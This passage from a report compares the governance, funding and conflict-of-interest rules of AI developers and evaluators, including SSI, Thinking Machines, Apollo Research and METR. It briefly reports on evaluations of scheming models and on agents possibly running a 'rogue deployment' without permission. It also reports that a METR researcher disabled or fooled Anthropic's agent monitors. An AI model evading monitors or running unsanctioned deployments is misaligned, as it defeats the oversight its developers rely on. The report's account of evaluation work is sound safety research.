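Companies gain points by publishing information. FLI gave 0 for any whistleblowing item on which it had no information, so DeepSeek's score of 0.0 means that FLI found no policy, not that DeepSeek punishes whistleblowers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies answered FLI's survey. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could lose points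 because it disagrees with that policy.

Regulation and development approach can also explain why a company publishes little about safety. As FLI explained to its experts, Chinese developers have less reason to publish voluntary promises because they must follow binding national rules. Mistral lets users download and modify its models. It complained that FLI's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no public whistleblowing policy.

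Companies also supply most of the evidence about themselves. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, and its score of 5.6 depends heavily on what it told FLI in the survey. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Companies still deserve credit for publishing policies, because outsiders can't hold them to promises they haven't read. But a company can improve its grade by writing a better policy without changing how it treats employees.

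Ratings go out of date quickly. SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to a framework from before February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. FLI took that change into account and criticised it severely, but stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October and before Anthropic's listing gave the founders 50.1% of general votes.

A rating is therefore most useful as a dated collection of evidence. For example, a reader updating Anthropic's B for governance in December 2026 would start with FLI's entry and add the Trust's new majority on the board, the founders' voting share and the late disclosure of the break-ins. Updates to OpenAI's C would include Christiano's appointment and the dismissal of the researchers. A reader who cares most about who controls the board might raise both grades, while one who cares most about whether bad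 news becomes public might lower them.

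## How smaller companies compare on the same questions

FLI's index covers nine model developers, so a reader who wants to judge a new safety start-up, an evaluation firm or a nonprofit has to ask the seven questions directly. The questions about releases need adapting for organisations without a frontier model. For an evaluation firm or a research nonprofit, the equivalent decision is whether to publish a finding that a developer would dislike and risk losing a client, a donor or access to a model.

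The table compares four smaller organisations with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the four are AI developers. Ilya Sutskever leads one and Mira Murati leads the other, and both left OpenAI in the year after its 2023 crisis.

| Organisation | Legal form | Who controls the board | Main sources of money | Rules on safety or conflicts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The Foundation appoints directors | Investors and customers | Preparedness Framework | Agreements with two states, test results |
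| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Trust elects four of seven, one with a committee's consent | Stockholders and customers | Responsible Scaling Policy | Stock market filings, Risk Reports, METR's reviews |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit company | Not disclosed | Venture capital firms, Alphabet, Nvidia | No framework known | Almost nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Murati, according to press reports | Venture capital and technology companies | No framework known | Some research |
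| Apollo Research | PBC since January 2026 | Three directors, one with a mission mandate | Clients, investors and donors | Conflict-of-interest rules | Evaluation reports, some with redactions |
| METR | Nonprofit | Its own directors | Donations | No payment from AI companies | Reports, funders and a conflict policy |

The two smaller developers have both raised billions of dollars. They are small in staff and in what they publish, but not in money.

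### Safe Superintelligence and the no-products argument

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company's one goal is to build AI that is safe and more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that, at the launch, the founders presented SSI's team, investors and business model as aligned with that goal, which they argued would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that SSI planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence.

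There is a reasonable argument for a safety company to sell nothing. It has no launch date to meet and no customers who might move to a rival, and its researchers can spend all their time on research. At OpenAI, employees said that GPT-4o's launch date had squeezed its safety tests into about a week. Conjecture, a London company that started in 2022, took the opposite approach and planned to fund its safety research by selling products.

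However, a company without revenue has to get its money from investors, as The Information pointed out when SSI launched. SSI has been very good at this:

- By September 2024 it had raised $1 billion, at a valuation of $5 billion.
- In early 2025 it was raising more at a valuation of over $30 billion, although it still had no revenue, according to Fortune (2025). The venture capital firm Greenoaks planned to put in $500 million.
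- In July 2026 Nvidia took a large stake. The companies did not disclose the price, but a source told The Information that it was several billion dollars, as reported in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

SSI had raised $7 billion in total by late August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

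SSI reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025. Investors who bought in at that price profit only if the company becomes worth more, and a tenfold return would require a valuation above $320 billion. They cannot expect that from a company that never sells anything, so SSI's policy of putting off sales postpones commercial pressure without removing it.

Having no earlier models to sell also concentrates the pressure on SSI in one decision, when to release its first. If OpenAI and SSI each had a new model that needed three more months of testing, OpenAI would lose some sales by waiting but could keep selling its older models. SSI would have no older models, and nearly all its value would depend on the one it was holding back. Investors who had already waited several years might well accept three more months if SSI had plenty of cash and no rival was close. They would be less patient if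 it needed more funding that quarter.

SSI would also make that decision without practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have learned from limited releases, in which a few organisations use a model before everyone else. If SSI's first release were a superintelligence, the company would be testing its procedures for the first time on the most dangerous model it had made.

#### What Nvidia's investment changed

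*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's money should let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. SSI had previously trained its systems on chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that few companies have backing from both of these rival chip makers.

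Nvidia and Alphabet are superstakeholders in SSI, since each supplies it with computing power and owns part of it. Having two gives Sutskever some protection, because he could turn to one if the other pressed for an early product. But both sell computing power to the whole industry, and neither has an obvious reason to want SSI to go slowly.

Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting "rare access" to research the company keeps secret. The public, meanwhile, had seen no product or demonstration in two years. Nvidia presumably wanted to know whether the research was promising, which is a different question from whether it was safe. Giving an outside safety assessor similar access would better support SSI's claim to put safety first.

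SSI's policy on products may be changing too. In July 2026, Exame described SSI as promising no release in the short term, but in August Globes reported that the company might be about to unveil a language model. A limited early release could be a sensible way to gain experience, but selling a model before reaching superintelligence would abandon the plan that the *Journal* described. No known charter provision or agreement would prevent Sutskever and his investors from doing so.

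#### The founders and Meta's offer

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and failed. It then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, along with his investment partner, CTech reported. Sutskever told staff and investors that the company was flattered by the interest but would see its work through. Gross left on 29 June, Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

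SSI's decision to stay independent is the best evidence in its favour. A sale would have paid investors and employees immediately and put the research under a company that sells products. This evidence is not conclusive, because the price is unknown and the owners may have expected to make more by waiting. A company with no products can also still lose people to rivals, as SSI did when one of its three founders left within about a year of its founding.

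His departure left more power with Sutskever, who now runs the company and directly manages its technical team. Sutskever once helped dismiss a chief executive he considered dishonest. The members of SSI's board are not publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could overrule or dismiss Sutskever.

SSI's secrecy makes all of this hard to check. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Its website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. Some of this is good security, because a thief who copied dangerous research could use it without SSI's safeguards. But SSI could publish its board's membership and its conditions for releasing a model without revealing any research.

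A developer can avoid investors as well as customers if it takes only donations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to build AI that is safe by design. SSI has raised more than 200 times as much, which gives a rough idea of how much funding a developer gives up when it doesn't offer investors a profit.

### Thinking Machines Lab and a founder who cannot lose a vote

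Thinking Machines Lab gives its founder, Murati, more formal control than Sutskever is known to have. She launched it in February 2025. By July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*. It had about 100 employees in 2026.

While the company was still negotiating that round, Fortune (2025) described reported terms that would give Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the other directors' four, so she could outvote them even if they all agreed. The final terms could differ, but Wikipedia also describes her as holding the deciding vote.

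According to the same entry, the founding shareholders' shares each carry 100 times as many votes as an ordinary share. Wikipedia is a weak source for a private company's charter. But if the entry is correct and everyone else has one vote per share, the founding shareholders have a majority as long as they own at least 1% of the stock, so new investors could own 98% of the company and still be unable to replace the board.

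This structure would have prevented OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, because the directors could not have dismissed the chief executive and employees would have had no dismissal to protest. Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive during that crisis, has good reasons to want stability.

A founder with this much power can also turn down investors who want a faster release, but nobody inside the company can stop her if she wants it herself. Because Thinking Machines is a PBC, she has to balance profit against the public interest, but she decides how. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, worth $240 million at the 2025 valuation, could sue over how she balances the two. Andreessen Horowitz might well own that much, but it invested to make money and would be unlikely to push for a delay.

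In Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), Thinking Machines complains that knowledge of how frontier systems are trained "is concentrated within the top research labs". It says it wants to work openly, although this need not mean releasing its models for download. Publishing research helps other scientists, but it does not show who would decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company could make that clear by publishing its voting terms and the tests a model must pass.

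### Apollo Research and the problem of paying clients

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, which means secretly working against the people who develop or use them. It began in 2023 as a project under a nonprofit sponsor and became a PBC in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its work was growing quickly and it could not expand fast enough as a nonprofit. It raised its first investment round from a group led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and set up a separate team to sell monitoring tools for AI coding agents.

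Apollo's change from a nonprofit to a business resembles OpenAI's, on a much smaller scale. Apollo handled one difficult part well, the transfer of intellectual property. The new company hired an outside firm to value what it wanted from the nonprofit, and paid that price. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring still dispute whether its nonprofit received enough. Apollo has not published the price, so outsiders cannot check the valuation.

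#### One mission seat out of three

Apollo's board has three seats. Apollo calls the third a "mission seat", for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Once the board grows to six seats, the sixth will also be a mission seat.

The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity for refusing. Few candidates for such a seat have shown more clearly that they will accept a personal loss to say what they think.

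The mission director cannot decide much with his vote alone. On a board of three, he needs one of the other two directors to agree with him. On a board of six, the two mission directors would need one more vote for a tie and two more for a majority. Apollo did not say in its announcement who can appoint or remove a mission director. If the investors or the chief executive can remove him, he has little more power than an adviser, apart from his vote. A fixed term during which nobody could remove him would at least let him record an objection and demand information without fear of losing his seat.

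#### Conflicts of interest

Apollo's customers include companies whose models it tests. Its policy is to ask them for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a profession that can support itself. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets four limits:

- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
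- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These are good rules, and the first is the most important. A tester who earned a bonus for a clean result would be nearly worthless. But a client can still pressure an evaluator for a favourable result if it can hire a different one next year. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an evaluator with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Apollo can reduce this risk by finding other sources of income, and philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work.

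Apollo's monitoring tools are another source of income, but they create the opposite conflict of interest, because reports that AI agents often deceive their users make the tools easier to sell. Apollo therefore has a reason to be gentle about a particular client and alarming about AI in general. These incentives affect different claims, so they don't cancel out. Mild conclusions about one developer's model and broad warnings that end in a recommendation to buy monitoring both warrant extra caution.

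Apollo Research's campaign for embedded evaluators raises a similar question, because Apollo could provide that service and joined OpenAI's pilot in November. That interest is a reason to check Apollo's argument, but the argument is still sound, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

The policy also seems to leave a gap, because it limits investment by the companies that Apollo evaluates but not by funds that own shares in those companies. A fund with stock in both Apollo and a developer might prefer a report that plays down the developer's problems. Apollo names its investors, so outsiders can look for such overlaps. Apollo could also ask each investor to declare its holdings in AI developers, and then publish the answers.

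Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a more direct tie, since Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Apollo's rules would forbid such an investment from a company it evaluates, though Goodfire mainly does research and builds tools rather than judging whether a model is ready for release. Goodfire is also one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, so it studies the models of its investor's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this has distorted its work, but readers of its findings about either company should know about the investment.

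### METR and the limits of refusing payment

METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, deals with the payment problem by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments. It names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

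METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. This matters because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own very valuable stock, and a negative report could reduce its value.

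METR's published rule covers employees but not investors. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Thinking Machines. This connection is distant, and METR's promise to disclose any conflict it cannot avoid should cover the serious cases. Still, the example shows how hard it is to find large donors with no financial link to AI, because so many wealthy people and firms have invested in it.

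Refusing payment makes it harder for METR to grow. Barnes said METR has to compete with AI companies' pay because it needs researchers who could work there instead. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR has to persuade donors to give this money, which would be a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget.

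#### Dependence on access

METR receives no fee that AI companies could withdraw, but it still depends on them for models and internal information. They give it free use of models for its evaluations, research and engineering, and a company that disliked a report could end that access.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down.

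The companies had no right to approve this report, an improvement on earlier arrangements in which METR had to submit some of its work for approval. However, METR acknowledged several compromises:

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information, and METR objected only when it thought the matter important enough.
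- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was hard to defend fully and not very relevant to the main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The right to leave silently could mislead readers the most. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after seeing METR's early results. The public report would look the same as if only four had joined, and it might make the industry look safer than it is. The terms were designed so that nobody outside could find out whether this happened, and no evidence suggests that it did.

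Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback. A reader choosing between two companies wants to know which has better safeguards, and METR is one of the few organisations that have seen inside both. METR presumably thought that companies would refuse to take part if the report ranked them. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

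METR has published unwelcome results, so that reply is a little too pessimistic. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to evade them in the same way. A company that wanted only praise would not have agreed to publish this, and Anthropic later gave METR wider access.

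METR has gained more freedom to report its findings over time. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it warned against thinking it had audited GPT-4 or the early Claude models. Those tests were informal and covered by confidentiality agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2026 it could publish its own conclusions about four companies. It gained this freedom through negotiation, so companies could take it back. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies how to limit the harm that an untrustworthy model can do, and it also depends on companies' agreement whenever it needs their unreleased models.

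Apollo therefore depends on clients who can stop paying, while METR, whose donors have no product to protect, depends on companies that can stop cooperating. An outsider can trust METR's rules more easily, because a complete ban on payment is simpler to judge than a promise to behave well when paid. Neither organisation can secure access alone. A law or regulator that guaranteed evaluators access would help both, and would make Apollo's fees less of a worry.

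### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Thinking Machines and Apollo both rely partly on PBC status, so it matters how easily a company can drop it. Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest example of a company that did. It kept Nevada's version for only about 13 months, until May 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Its stated purpose during that time was to do significant overall good for society and the environment.

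xAI did not announce the charter amendment that ended its public benefit status, although outsiders can obtain the charter. A year later, a Fortune (2025) article still listed xAI beside Anthropic as a company that had chosen the public benefit form. xAI made the same claim in its court filings against OpenAI, and the change became widely known only in August 2025.

When xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, it also escaped the reporting duties that came with it. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of the company's positive impact and a public report on it. Delaware law doesn't require an outside assessment or a public report.

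Delaware companies can also give up PBC status easily. The investment firm Variant points out in *AI Governance* that this takes a simple majority vote of stockholders, so whoever controls most of the votes decides whether the company remains a PBC. At Thinking Machines, that would be the founding shareholders if the reported 100-to-one voting rule is accurate. At Anthropic, the other stockholders could not drop the status alone if the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote. At OpenAI, the Foundation must consent to any change to the part of the charter that states the mission.

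xAI's later history shows another way for the form to lose its force. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026 in an exchange of shares that valued it at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. If xAI had still been a PBC and had kept that status as a subsidiary, SpaceX would have been its only stockholder. Since only stockholders can sue over the balance between profit and the public interest, SpaceX would have had to sue the directors of a company it controlled.

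xAI's example shows that a company can give up its PBC status, although most PBCs have kept theirs. A reader should therefore treat the status as true only as of a particular date, and check it in the current charter, obtained from the state where the company is registered, rather than rely on the company's website, its court papers or the press. The example does not show that PBC status made xAI safer while it lasted.

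### What changes when an organisation is small

A small organisation has fewer people who could stop its founder. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote their special share. After Gross left, SSI had two founders, one of whom is chief executive. Apollo's board has three members, so two are a majority. Having so few people makes decisions quick, which is useful when a test goes wrong, but a single friendship or resignation can change who is in control.

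Small companies may also postpone the parts of a governance structure that would limit them. Luthien, a young AI safety company that is becoming a PBC, has created a board seat for an outside "Mission Guardian" but has not filled it or set a deadline for doing so. The founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes, so they hold a voting majority as long as they own more than 12.5% of the stock. Luthien presents this as a way to protect the mission from investors through its early funding rounds, and it may work, but for now nobody is positioned to protect the mission if the founders themselves drift from it.

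Staff who report concerns are also easier to identify in a small company. If only four people know about a worrying test result, making the report anonymous does little to hide who sent it. An outside lawyer or regulator who can receive reports directly is more useful to a company of 20 than another internal hotline.

#### Legal thresholds

The law requires less of small developers. California's SB 53 imposes the most duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework and provide an anonymous reporting channel. A threshold makes sense for most start-ups, which would struggle to pay for compliance and whose models pose little danger.

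The $500 million revenue threshold fits SSI badly, because a company with no revenue stays below it however powerful its models are. If tenfold more computing power let SSI train one of the world's most capable systems, it would still not have to publish a framework. It would have to report critical safety incidents, because that duty depends on computing power alone. SSI's no-products policy thus exempts it from some legal oversight. A threshold based only on computing power, or on computing power and total funding, would close this gap.

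#### Few decisions to learn from

Small organisations also have short records. SSI has never publicly faced a decision about releasing a model, so its record provides no evidence of whether it would delay one. Even one good decision would be weak evidence. Overseers who make the right choice only half the time would have a 50% chance of getting a single decision right, but only about a 1.6% chance of getting six right in a row.

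Outsiders can count other decisions at an evaluation organisation by looking for reports that a developer plainly disliked, redactions that the evaluator disputed in public, and contracts that ended after a critical finding. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors is one such decision. For a developer without products, the equivalent could be a training run that it stopped, if it were willing to describe one.

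### When a simple structure may be safer

Some people would see the thin governance of small organisations as an advantage. An elaborate structure gives people more to fight over, and the strong formal powers OpenAI's directors held in 2023 failed within days. In a simple company, everyone knows who is responsible. Outsiders can also understand METR's ban on payment quickly, whereas few understand Anthropic's five share classes. Fried and Reiter's warning about self-appointed guardians supports this view, since a company without guardians cannot have a destructive fight between guardians and investors.

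The amount of money at stake matters even more than the structure. A nonprofit like METR has no stock, so its employees have no shares to sell. Its directors could turn down or stop a doubtful project, or even close the organization, without answering to investors who had put in billions of dollars. An evaluation firm's mistakes can give false reassurance, which is serious, but the firm cannot release a dangerous model of its own.

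This argument is strong for METR and fairly strong for Apollo, as long as Apollo's product business stays small. It does not work for SSI or Thinking Machines, because a simple structure is safe only when the stakes are low. Both companies have few employees and simple control, but they also have billion-dollar investors and want to build very powerful AI. A team of 20 could cause as much harm as a team of 2,000 if it built a superintelligence.

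A company with a simple structure may also wait too long to add protections. Variant argues that founders should add them early, because later funding rounds make it harder to give up control. Variant invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in telling founders how to organise them, but DeepMind's failed negotiations with Google support its argument. A founder who prefers to start simply could decide in advance when to add protections. The charter could require an independent director with a protected seat before the company raises its first $1 billion or trains its first model above California's computing threshold. SSI raised its first $1 billion within about three months of its founding.
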